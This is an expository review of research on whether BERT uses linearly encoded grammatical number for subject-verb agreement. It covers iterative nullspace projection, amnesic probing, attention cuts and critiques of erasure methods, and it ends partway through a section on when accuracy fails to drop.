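# Causal probing of how BERT uses grammatical number for agreement

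## Information a model encodes and information it uses

Language models such as BERT turn each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revise that vector layer by layer. Researchers can often train a simple classifier to read grammatical information from a vector, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. But the model may not use the information the classifier finds. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) investigated whether BERT uses the information about grammatical number that a classifier can find in its vectors when it chooses between "goes" and "go".

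"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" (Lasri et al., 2022) concludes that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, meaning a set of directions in the vector space that separate singular from plural. Erasing those directions at the right word and layer made BERT choose the wrong verb form far more often, while erasing as many randomly chosen directions had almost no effect. The paper also found that BERT uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and that information about number moves from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words. Critics of erasure dispute how much such a drop in accuracy proves.

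### BERT and the agreement task

BERT dates from 2018. The version in question, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and at each layer every word position has a vector of 768 numbers, its representation. BERT learned by filling gaps: a marker hides a word, and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. This makes it easy to test on grammar. Take "The boy that holds the keys ____ to the movies", with the marker in the gap. BERT succeeds if

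p(goes | context) > p(go | context)

and fails if the inequality runs the other way. "Boy" is the cue, the noun that fixes the number, and the hidden verb is the target. "Keys" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between them.

The task comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), who tested in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* whether an older kind of network that reads word by word learns sentence structure. Any present-tense verb in a corpus can serve as a test item, with the form in the text as the correct answer, so they could easily collect about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia. Most are easy, and even a network that saw only the nouns before the verb got about 95 percent right. The hard items are those with attractors, which are nouns before the verb that differ in number from its subject. When the last noun before the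 verb was an attractor, a network that saw only common nouns was wrong 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for the network that saw every word.

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted items from the Linzen dataset to BERT and found that BERT-base was correct on 96 or 97 percent of them, whether the sentence had one attractor or four. BERT has an advantage because it also has access to the words after the verb. In a sentence like "the keys are ornaments", the last noun reveals the verb's number, so Goldberg dropped the items with "is" and "are". Lasri and colleagues also used the Linzen dataset and took BERT's competence on it as established.

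### Diagnostic, behavioural and causal probing

The usual way to look for a property inside a model is diagnostic probing. Researchers freeze the model, collect its representations and train a classifier, the probe, to predict the property from them. A good score shows that the representations contain information about the property, but it does not show that the model uses it. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't involve the model's own predictions. He describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every example the model was trained on, so it was useless for the model's task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. Flexible probes can also memorise randomly assigned labels, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the model, which is one reason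 many researchers prefer linear probes.

Behavioural probing, such as the agreement test, examines only a model's outputs. It uses no outside classifier that could affect the result, but a score of 97 percent doesn't show which internal states produced it.

In causal probing, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and observe how the output changes. Early results conflicted. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and others, in 2018, used a number probe to adjust a network's internal states and saw agreement improve on sentences built to test it. Elazar and others introduced amnesic probing, which erases a property and measures the change in behaviour. They found that erasing a property could harm the model's performance only slightly, even when the property was very easy to read from the model.

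Lasri and colleagues call their method usage-based probing. They pick a behavioural task that requires a property such as grammatical number, use diagnostic probes to find an encoding of that property, erase the encoding, and run the task again. An encoding is a subspace of the representation space from which the property can be read. They call it functional if the model relies on it to make predictions, and spurious if a probe can read the property from it but the model doesn't rely on it.

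Philosophers of cognitive science make a similar distinction. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out an information criterion (the model's internal states bear information about a property), a use criterion (the model uses that information to perform a task), and a third criterion, that the states could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the first is met. Testing the second requires an intervention that reduces the information for every plausible way the rest of the model might decode it, while leaving the vector otherwise unchanged. The output must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the intervention brings both to 50 percent, that is evidence that the model uses number. If "was" rises to 99 percent instead, the prediction is worse, but this isn't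 evidence that the model uses number. The agreement test partly avoids this problem because it compares two forms of the same verb and ignores probability that shifts to other words.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, regards Harding's account as largely complementary to his own but objects that it ties representation to a particular task. He points out that a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one trip. By his standard, the agreement task alone would be weak evidence that BERT represents number in general. It can still show that BERT uses number for agreement, which was Lasri and colleagues' aim.

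### The argument and its first premise

Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Solving the agreement task requires information about number.
2. BERT solves the agreement task.
3. So BERT uses information about number.
4. If erasing an encoding of number harms BERT's performance on the task, that encoding is functional.

The third step is in place before any erasure, so erasure only has to show which encoding BERT uses. This is an advantage over erasing a property and hoping that ordinary word prediction depends on it. In that case, if the model performs as well as before, it may never have needed the property. Agreement requires number, so if performance is unchanged here, the number information came from somewhere else.

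"Number" in the first premise can mean the number of the subject noun or any sign of singular or plural in the sentence, and only the wider reading is safe. In "This sheep ____ to the movies", the noun has the same form in singular and plural, but "this" shows that it is singular. Another verb can also show the number, as "holds" does in "The sheep that holds the keys ____ to the movies". The standard example about the boy also contains "holds", so BERT could get that sentence right with no number information at the position of "boy", provided it had picked up the number of "holds".

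If BERT still performs well after number is erased at the noun, it may still use the noun's encoding in sentences that offer no other clue to number. Lasri and colleagues acknowledge that a determiner could reveal the number, but they take the noun to be the core source because accuracy fell by up to about 40 percent when they stopped every position from drawing on the noun across a range of layers.

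A model can also do well on agreement tests without a general notion of number. In the Linzen corpus, 32 percent of subjects are plural, so a program that always answers "singular" is right 68 percent of the time. A model might also have memorized word combinations. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested for this by filling fixed sentence patterns with random words of the right category and number, which gives sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects". They balanced singular and plural so that guessing scores 50 percent. BERT scored well on most patterns without an attractor, but close to chance when an embedded phrase containing an attractor separated the subject from the verb. When they replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences, changing the subject had little effect on accuracy, and changing words close to the verb often reduced it more.

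Goldberg's earlier figure for meaningless sentences is much better, 81 percent with one attractor, but it comes from 63 sentence pairs and doesn't distinguish between constructions. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) reports a result somewhere between these two, using several copies of BERT trained from scratch to isolate the influence of verb frequency. Their behaviour was consistent with a general agreement rule that breaks down when it conflicts with strong expectations from training.

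The Linzen sentences and part of BERT's training text both come from Wikipedia, so familiar word patterns may well account for some of the 97 percent. This weakens, but does not defeat, the inference from "BERT solves the task" to "BERT uses number", at least if number means one property common to all nouns. If BERT relied on separately memorized word pairs, its accuracy should mostly survive the erasure of a few directions that all nouns share, so a large drop would count against that explanation.

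### How much number a linear probe can read

Before erasing anything, Lasri and colleagues checked that number was readable in the first place. They measured it as V-information, a quantity defined by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Shannon's mutual information measures what a vector tells an observer with unlimited computing power. V-information limits the observer to a chosen family of classifiers, V. With R for the representation and N for number,

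Iᵥ(R → N) = Hᵥ(N) − Hᵥ(N | R)

Here Hᵥ(N) is the lowest average surprise, log 1/q(n), that any classifier q in the family can reach without seeing the representation, and Hᵥ(N | R) is the lowest it can reach after seeing it. The family in this case contains the linear probes

p(singular | r) = σ(θ·r + b)

Such a probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in r by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ. If 32 percent of the words are plural, then without r the uncertainty about whether a word is plural is roughly 0.90 bits, which is the most a probe can remove. A probe that always gave the right answer a probability of 99 percent would remove about 0.89 bits.

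V-information was near its maximum at every layer for nouns and visible verbs, because the word itself usually shows its number. For masked verbs, it was zero at layer 0, where the mask token has the same vector in every sentence because no context has come in yet. It then rose steadily, and by the middle layers nearly all the uncertainty about number was gone. Lasri and colleagues interpret this as masked verbs acquiring number over the first seven layers.

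Through the first six layers, the weights θ learned by noun probes and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically predicted the wrong number for nouns. Ambiguous words such as "hit", which is singular as a noun and plural as a verb, may be responsible. From layer 6 on, the weights of probes for masked verbs aligned with those of probes for visible verbs.

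Separate linear probes for nouns and verbs point in opposing directions, yet a single probe trained on nouns and verbs together accurately predicted the number of both. This probe can't point the same way as the two separate ones, so number must be readable along more than one direction. Probe accuracy can't show which of these directions BERT uses, because all of the probes are accurate and some of the information they pick up could be spurious.

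### Must a model's information be readable to be used?

Lasri and colleagues call extractability a necessary condition for use: if BERT uses number, a probe should be able to extract it. They appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that no computation on a vector can increase its Shannon information about anything else. If BERT's prediction depends on number, then the representations from which BERT computed it must already contain number. (This has to mean the representations at all positions taken together. In the early layers the masked verb has little number information of its own, and BERT fetches it from other words later.)

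The theorem applies to Shannon information but not to V-information, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information but greatly increases the usable information.

A network could use number information that a linear probe cannot detect. Suppose two entries of a vector are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the word is singular exactly when the two signs match. Neither entry alone helps predict number, and no weighted sum of the two does better than a blind guess, so the linear V-information is zero. A further layer with a non-linear step could still compute number perfectly.

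So the condition is secure only in a form that rules out almost nothing, because the theorem doesn't support the more informative form. Earlier work cited by Lasri and colleagues argues that, under a weak assumption, contextual representations contain as much Shannon information as the original sentence. On that view, number is always present in the representations, so passing the check means very little.

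*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several non-linear encodings found in practice, including days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but linear probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The model did encode the pieces linearly, but by whose they were instead of by color. The survey also lists evidence that plurality is encoded linearly, though that evidence comes from the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B, not from BERT.

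The gap in the argument does little to weaken the check for nouns and visible verbs, because the linear probes succeeded on them. BERT could still use a non-linear encoding alongside the linear one, and an erasure aimed at linear probes might leave it intact. The gap matters more for masked verbs. Their V-information at layer 0 is truly zero, since identical vectors can't carry any information about number. The rise after that could mean either that number information is arriving from other words or that information already present is changing into a form a linear probe can read. The V-information curve looks the same in both cases, so it shows only the latest layer at which the masked verb could have first received its number.

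## Erasing number from BERT and measuring agreement

Lasri and colleagues tested which of the readable directions BERT depends on by removing directions from its vectors while it ran and checking whether it still predicted the right verb form.

### How the erasure works

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Null It Out* to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors so that, for example, hiring software couldn't use them.

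INLP starts from a trained linear probe and changes the vector r just enough to bring the probe's score θ·r to zero, by multiplying r by the matrix

P = I − θθᵀ / ||θ||²

Here I is the identity matrix, and ||θ||² is the sum of the squared weights. Applying P to r gives r − (θ·r / ||θ||²)θ, which removes the part of r that points along θ and keeps the part at right angles to it. The nullspace is the set of vectors that the probe scores as zero, and P moves r to the nearest point in it.

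For example, in two dimensions, if θ = (3, 4) and r = (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10 and ||θ||² is 9 + 16 = 25. P therefore subtracts 10/25 of θ, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaving r' = (0.8, −0.6). The score of r' is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the probe's output is the same for this word as for every other word that has gone through P.

One step is usually not enough, because a new probe can often find the property again. Suppose r was a singular noun and a plural noun has the vector (−2, 0). P moves the plural noun to (−1.28, 0.96), where the old probe gives it a score of zero too. But the two nouns still have different vectors. A new probe with the weights (4, −3) gives the singular noun 5 and the plural noun −8, so it separates them without difficulty. The trouble is that θ did not run along the line joining the two nouns, which has the direction (4, 1). Projecting out (4, 1) would have made them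 coincide in a single step. (Some newer methods work from the class averages in roughly this way, and Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that they disturb the rest of the vector less than INLP does.)

INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected vectors, projects out its direction, trains a third, and continues until no linear probe succeeds. The full erasure is the product of all the steps:

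r' = Pₖ … P₂P₁r

Each new direction INLP removes is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so for a property with two values, every round removes one dimension. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 49 percent, but a small non-linear network could still recover gender 85 percent of the time. Erasing number with INLP can also leave information that a non-linear network could recover.

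### The design of the test

The experimental design comes from *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They ran INLP on BERT's vectors until the last probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of what always guessing the most common label would achieve, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions reduces BERT's accuracy as much, the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT uses the property.

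Their results show why the random-direction control matters. Erasing each word's grammatical role, a property with 41 possible values, removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy on words it could see in the input fell from 94 percent to 7 percent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 percent, so most of the drop came from removing that many dimensions. Probes of BERT's last layer could also tell whether a word began or ended a phrase with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent from guessing. Erasing this information from that layer did not lower BERT's accuracy, so BERT didn't need it there, although Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer might have used it.

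Lasri and colleagues trained separate projectors to erase number at each layer for nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and a mix of nouns and verbs. The noun projectors removed only 17 to 70 directions, at most about 9 percent of the dimensions, and the masked-verb projectors removed 1 to 44. In each test, the researchers replaced the vector at one position in one layer with its projected version, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms.

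### Erasure at the noun and at the verb

The following table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy fell when Lasri and colleagues erased noun number at the cue or masked-verb number at the target.

| Layer | Directions erased at cue | Fall in accuracy | Directions erased at target | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
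| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions had very little effect. The largest loss was 6 points, from removing 17 directions from the noun at layer 0. Removing one random direction from the masked verb at layer 0 led to a loss of 3 points, and the loss everywhere else was at most 1 point. The masked verb at layer 0 is also a useful check on the method, because the mask token has no context yet and so contains no number to erase. The 4 points lost when number was erased there must come from disturbing the vector, which fits the 3 points lost when a random direction was removed.

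Erasing number at the noun in an early layer lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points. If BERT starts at the 97 percent that Goldberg measured, it ends at about 65 percent, slightly below the 68 percent that a program would get on the sentences of Linzen and colleagues by ignoring them and always answering "singular". BERT could reach this accuracy without always answering "singular" itself, by making mistakes on both singular and plural subjects, for example by agreeing with some other noun.

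Erasing number at the target, the masked verb, had surprisingly little effect on agreement in the early layers. At layer 1, the erasure reduced a probe's accuracy there by 33 points, so a lot of number information had been readable, but agreement fell by only 1 point. The same held through layer 8.

The likely explanation is that BERT can restore the erased number. In every layer, attention lets each position take in information from the others, and the erasure changed only one position. If the masked verb loses its number at layer 3, the noun and other words still have theirs, and later layers can copy it back to the verb. By layer 10 or 11, there is little opportunity left for this, so the erasure harms agreement. Lasri and colleagues checked for recovery by running probes on the masked verb in the layers after each erasure. Agreement suffered only where the loss of number was irreversible.

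Elazar and colleagues had seen something similar with parts of speech. For visible words, erasing this information from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasures in higher layers. For masked words the pattern reversed, and an erasure at layer 2 left lasting damage. Because later layers don't always recover erased information, the probes on them are an important part of the evidence here.

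The noun shows the reverse pattern. Erasing its number from layer 9 on did not hurt agreement, although probes at the noun lost 37 to 41 points. The natural explanation is that the information needed for agreement had already passed to the other words. A probe can detect number at the noun in all 13 sets of vectors, but the agreement task depends on it there only up to layer 8.

### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

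Lasri and colleagues then swapped the projectors, applying those trained on visible or masked verbs at the cue and those trained on nouns at the target. Neither swap harmed agreement, and they concluded that BERT relies on distinct encodings of number for the cue and the target. There are signs of a similar division in other models. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found separate "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb" features in Pythia-70M, a small model that reads from left to right.

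The cross-tests also serve as a second control, arguably a better one than removing random directions. A random direction is unlikely to encode much information, but the verb projectors remove directions that do encode information about words. BERT's agreement still persists when these projectors are applied to a noun, which makes it less likely that INLP simply damages every vector it is applied to.

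The separation is less clear in the early layers than the word "distinct" suggests, because the noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions there. Replacing θ with −θ leaves θθᵀ unchanged, so projecting out a direction also projects out its opposite. In the example above, the weights (−3, −4) would have given the same r' as (3, 4). If the noun and verb directions had been exactly opposite, erasing one would have erased the other, and the verb projectors should have done as much harm at the cue as the noun projectors.

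Erasing the verb direction from nouns did not harm agreement, so the verb and noun directions must be only partly opposed. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, projecting out the verb direction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of a signal along the noun direction. Nothing remains if c = −1, but if c = −0.5, the directions still clearly oppose each other and 75 percent of the signal survives, which could well be enough for BERT to tell singular from plural. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs got the number of nouns systematically wrong, and consistently wrong answers are as informative as right ones. The verb direction must therefore carry some information about noun number in those layers, though BERT could do without it.

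The comparison is also limited because the noun encoding matters for agreement up to layer 8, while the masked-verb encoding matters from layer 9. At any given layer, the cross-test therefore compares an encoding that BERT needs with one that it doesn't. At layer 3, for example, the masked-verb projector removes information that BERT can replace even at the verb itself. The results show that a projector trained on one kind of word doesn't remove the information BERT needs from the other, but they don't include a comparison at a layer where BERT clearly depends on both encodings.

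The mixed projector gives the paper's clearest case of BERT encoding number without using it. The probe trained on nouns and verbs together also detected number in masked verbs, but when Lasri and colleagues applied its projector at the target, agreement accuracy hardly changed. Applying it at the cue did lower accuracy.

Erasing number with the mixed projector at layers 10 and 11 barely affects agreement, although BERT still needs number at the masked verb there. Erasing it with the masked-verb projector at the same layers causes losses of 29 and 33 points. The mixed projector acts on the same vector and removes directions from which a probe can read number. Two explanations for other harmless erasures don't apply here. Early erasure at the verb may be harmless because BERT restores the number later, but few layers remain after 10 and 11. Late erasure at the noun may be harmless because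 the number has already moved to other positions, but here the erasure is at the masked verb, where BERT still needs it. The directions that separate singular from plural for all words at once are evidently not the ones BERT needs at the masked verb in these layers.

This shows that BERT doesn't need the mixed encoding at the target, but not that it never uses it. If the vector encodes number twice, BERT might use both copies but be able to work with either one. Even so, someone who had trained only the mixed probe would have seen near-perfect accuracy and could easily have concluded that BERT uses that probe's directions to choose the verb.

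### The route from noun to verb

Erasure shows when BERT needs number at the noun and when it needs it at the verb, but not how the information gets from one to the other. To study this, Lasri and colleagues interfered with attention. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much every position takes in from every other. In one experiment, they set the weight from the target to the cue to zero in all 12 heads, so the masked verb could not draw on the noun directly. In another, they set the weights from all positions to the cue to zero, which also stopped other words from picking up the noun's number and passing it along. They ran both experiments on single layers and on every range of consecutive layers.

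Cutting connections in a single layer had almost no effect in either experiment. Across a range of layers, cutting only the direct connection between the noun and the verb lowered accuracy by about 10 percent, while cutting every connection to the noun lowered it by up to about 40 percent. Most of the number information must therefore reach the verb through other words. This also helps explain why BERT recovers so well from early erasures at the verb, since it can get the number again from several places.

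The 40-point drop reflects more than the loss of number, because cutting all attention to the noun hides everything about it, including which noun it is. It also stops the noun's position from attending to itself. The drop would take BERT from about 97 percent to about 57 percent, which is worse than always answering "singular". Perhaps BERT then makes the verb agree with another noun that it can still attend to.

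The paper gives several different ranges of layers for the transfer:

- Layers 3 to 8, in the summary of its findings.
- The first seven layers, from the rise in what probes could read at the masked verb.
- The first eight layers, from the erasures at the noun.
- Layers 6 to 10, where cutting direct attention was enough for nearly the full effect.
- Layers 2 to 8, where cutting all attention to the noun did the most harm.

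The probing and erasure results contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different events. A probe can detect number at the masked verb as early as layer 1, but BERT can lose that early copy without consequence. Erasure at the noun shows when later layers stop depending on the noun's number. It lowers agreement performance by close to 30 points through layer 5, then by 22, 9, 4 and 0 points at layers 6 to 9. So the part of the transfer that BERT can't do without seems to happen mostly after layer 5. A start at layer 3 is hard to see in these numbers. Lasri and colleagues concede that the erasures make it difficult to pinpoint the exact layers, and say only that the information passes before layer 8.

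At layer 8, erasing number at the noun lowers the agreement score by 4 points, while erasing it at the verb doesn't lower the score, although BERT still has to choose a verb form. Either other words carry the number at that layer, or the noun and the verb both have a copy and one is enough. Erasing one position at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, but the attention cuts favor the first. So do the results of Hao and Linzen (2023), who found in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* that number is spread over several positions in the middle layers, particularly in sentences with more than one clue to it.

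## Whether a drop after erasure shows use

When Lasri and colleagues erased number at the noun in an early layer, BERT's accuracy fell by about 30 points, and they concluded that BERT uses the encoding they had erased. That conclusion follows only if the loss of number caused the drop. INLP may have removed other information along with number, or damaged the vector in general. It can also be wrong to infer from the absence of a drop that BERT doesn't use the erased encoding, because a vector may contain the same information twice.

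### Information that goes along with number

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticize amnesic probing in general. They argue that a probe for one property tends to rely on correlated features too, even if it could reach perfect accuracy without them. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages those features.

They prove this for probes that maximize the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic probes approach the same solution when trained long enough on separable data. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with gender and profession, and made-up numbers can show how it arises. Suppose the first entry of a vector encodes gender and the second profession. Two men have the vectors (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two women have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates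 the men from the women with a margin of 1. The sum of both entries separates them with a margin of √2, about 1.41, because the man and woman nearest the first dividing line also differ in profession. The probe with the widest margin therefore gives profession as much weight as gender, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

Projecting out the direction (1, 1) moves the first man and the first woman to the same point, (0, 0). A classifier that reads only the second entry does not use gender, but after the projection it can no longer tell these two people's professions apart. A second round of INLP would project out (1, −1) and reduce all four vectors to zero. A researcher who saw the classifier fail would wrongly conclude that it had used gender.

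Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They trained a classifier that didn't use negation by giving it only examples that all had the same value for that property. INLP should have left this classifier's accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP.

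This false alarm can't arise in quite the same way in the agreement task, because BERT can't solve that task without number. But Lasri and colleagues could still have identified the wrong encoding. INLP might have removed an encoding of number that BERT doesn't use, along with a correlated feature that it needs, perhaps one that helps it recognize the noun as the subject.

Lasri and colleagues respond to the criticism that erasure removes too much by citing their cross-tests, in which projectors trained on verbs hardly affected BERT when applied to nouns, and vice versa. This doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues, because the features that correlate with number in verbs may well differ from those that correlate with it in nouns. A verb projector could therefore leave the relevant noun features intact.

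Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the number paper, later shared this concern in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022). It lists the number paper among studies that intervene on representations. It warns that it is often impossible to ensure such an intervention changes only the intended property, and advises caution about causal conclusions without that guarantee.

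Their alternative is to change the sentence before giving it to the model. They worked in Spanish, where "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código" if the programmer is a woman. Their program finds each noun in a sentence's grammatical tree, changes its gender or number, and adjusts the articles and adjectives that depend on it. A native speaker checked 100 of the results and accepted 73 percent overall and 70 percent of those with a changed number.

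These sentence pairs also showed that much of a probe's accuracy can come from correlated features. Probes predicted gender from whole-sentence vectors with over 90 percent accuracy on ordinary text, but only about 60 percent once the data included the changed sentences.

Changing "boy" to "boys" can't replace erasure because it changes number at every layer and position that the noun influences. It would show that BERT responds to number but not which encoding it uses. Pairs of sentences that differ in this way would be more useful as training data for the probes. The two versions of a noun share their meaning and context, so a probe can't separate them by cues such as topic. In multilingual BERT, Amini and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for nearly 20 percent of the variation these changes produced and largely separated singular from plural.

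Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, also discuss the number paper by name. They object to measuring information with an outside classifier, and they use a toy example to show why removing all information about number is the wrong goal. Suppose a model produces only two verb forms, "walk" as a plural 30 percent of the time and "goes" as a singular 70 percent of the time. One entry of its vector encodes number and another encodes the lemma, the dictionary form "walk" or "go". The uncertainty about number is

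−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

In this model, the number can always be determined from the lemma, so the lemma entry alone contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Setting the number entry to zero is the correct erasure, but all 0.88 bits remain. Removing them would require erasing the lemma too, which would leave nothing in the vector.

INLP removes information until no linear probe can detect number. Where words occur mostly in the singular or mostly in the plural, the lemma helps predict number, so INLP can remove information about the lemma too. The agreement test largely avoids this problem at the masked verb, because "goes" and "go" have the same lemma and losing it should make both less likely without favoring either. The loss could matter more at the noun, since BERT may need to know which noun it is to identify the subject.

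Guerner and colleagues split each vector into a number part and a remainder, then combine the number part from one sentence with the remainder from another sentence chosen at random. In the toy example, "walk" is then paired with singular number 70 percent of the time, as "go" is, so the lemma no longer predicts number. They measure the remaining information with the language model's word probabilities. By this measure, zeroing the number entry erases the information about number completely.

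Guerner and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-2 large and Llama 2, using sentences from the Linzen dataset. They found the number direction with LEACE, which removes in one step everything a linear probe can read about a property. For number, this took only one dimension. Erasing it removed 78 percent of the information about number in GPT-2 and 76 percent in Llama 2, while information about other aspects of the next word remained practically intact. On its own, the dimension carried only 52 and 55 percent of the number information, so it did not fully capture number. But when they replaced a vector's value along this dimension with one from a singular or plural context, the models chose the matching verb form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one.

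A precise intervention on number is therefore possible, at least in the vector from which these models predict the next word. This may not hold for BERT's representations of nouns in early layers, and INLP is a less precise method.

### Damage from too many projections

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, criticize INLP in general for using more projections than necessary. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors. Their own method, mean projection, needed one. Applied to number, it would project out the direction

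w = μₚₗ − μₛ₉

where μₚₗ is the average vector of the plural words and μₛ₉ that of the singular words. After the projection, the two averages coincide.

This is enough to bring linear V-information, the number paper's own measure, to zero. Once the averages coincide, any linear probe gives singular and plural words the same average score. The probe's surprise is a convex function of its score, so on average it can't be lower than if every word received that average score. But a probe that gives every word the same score makes no use of the vectors. (A probe might still beat guessing in accuracy, for instance if a few outliers pull one average away from most of its class.)

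By that measure, removing one direction would have been enough at the noun, where INLP removed between 17 and 70. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP had side effects on their word vectors, including better scores on a word-similarity test, and that they could get the same effects by adding random projections after mean projection. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to act much like random projections.

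A few random projections may do little harm to a vector, but hundreds can ruin it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who also examine the method in general, repeated three of the erasures that Elazar and colleagues had done on BERT. The table shows how accurately BERT then predicted words it could see in the input. Its accuracy before erasure was 94.12 percent. Each "random" column gives its accuracy after the same number of random projections as in the column to its left.

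| Property erased | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

INLP used 779 projections to erase grammatical roles (dependency labels), but the same number of random projections did even more harm, so the drop after erasure is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. INLP also failed this control for fine-grained parts of speech, although it had passed in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors, such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP takes.

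Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. Both provide evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, but the loss is 15 or 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. So even when INLP correctly indicates that a model uses a property, the size of the drop may greatly exaggerate how much the model depends on it.

Number is a much easier case because it has only two values. INLP therefore needs to remove far fewer directions, and removing as many random ones hardly affected agreement. Random removal also did little damage in tests of other two-valued properties. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions to erase the starts of phrases and 22 to erase their ends, and removing the same numbers of random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.25 and 0.14 points. General damage this small can't explain a 32-point drop in agreement. INLP still isn't perfectly precise on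 number. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports a selectivity of 0.78 out of 1 for it in BERT's final layer.

Elazar and colleagues used a second control, which the number paper does not report. After erasing a property, they added a vector that encoded its correct value and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. For grammatical roles, accuracy recovered only to 74 percent, so INLP must have removed other useful information too. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran this control, accuracy returned to 87 percent after INLP and to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE.

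For agreement, this control would show little, because the subject's number determines the correct verb. A retrained layer could learn to choose "goes" whenever the added vector indicated a singular, even if INLP had badly damaged everything else. A better control would leave BERT's weights unchanged and restore only the part of the noun's original vector that lies along w. If this recovered most of the 32 points, the other directions could not have mattered much. It would be even simpler to repeat the experiment with mean projection and see whether removing one direction causes a similar drop.

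### When accuracy does not fall

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) describe in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* how causal probing can miss information that a model uses. Their argument concerns the method in general, but their experiments are about sentence structure, not number.

They imagine a vector made of two copies of the same information. The model uses the first copy, but the probe happens to learn from the second. If researchers change the vector to alter the probe's output, they change only the second copy. The model's output stays the same, so the researchers wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

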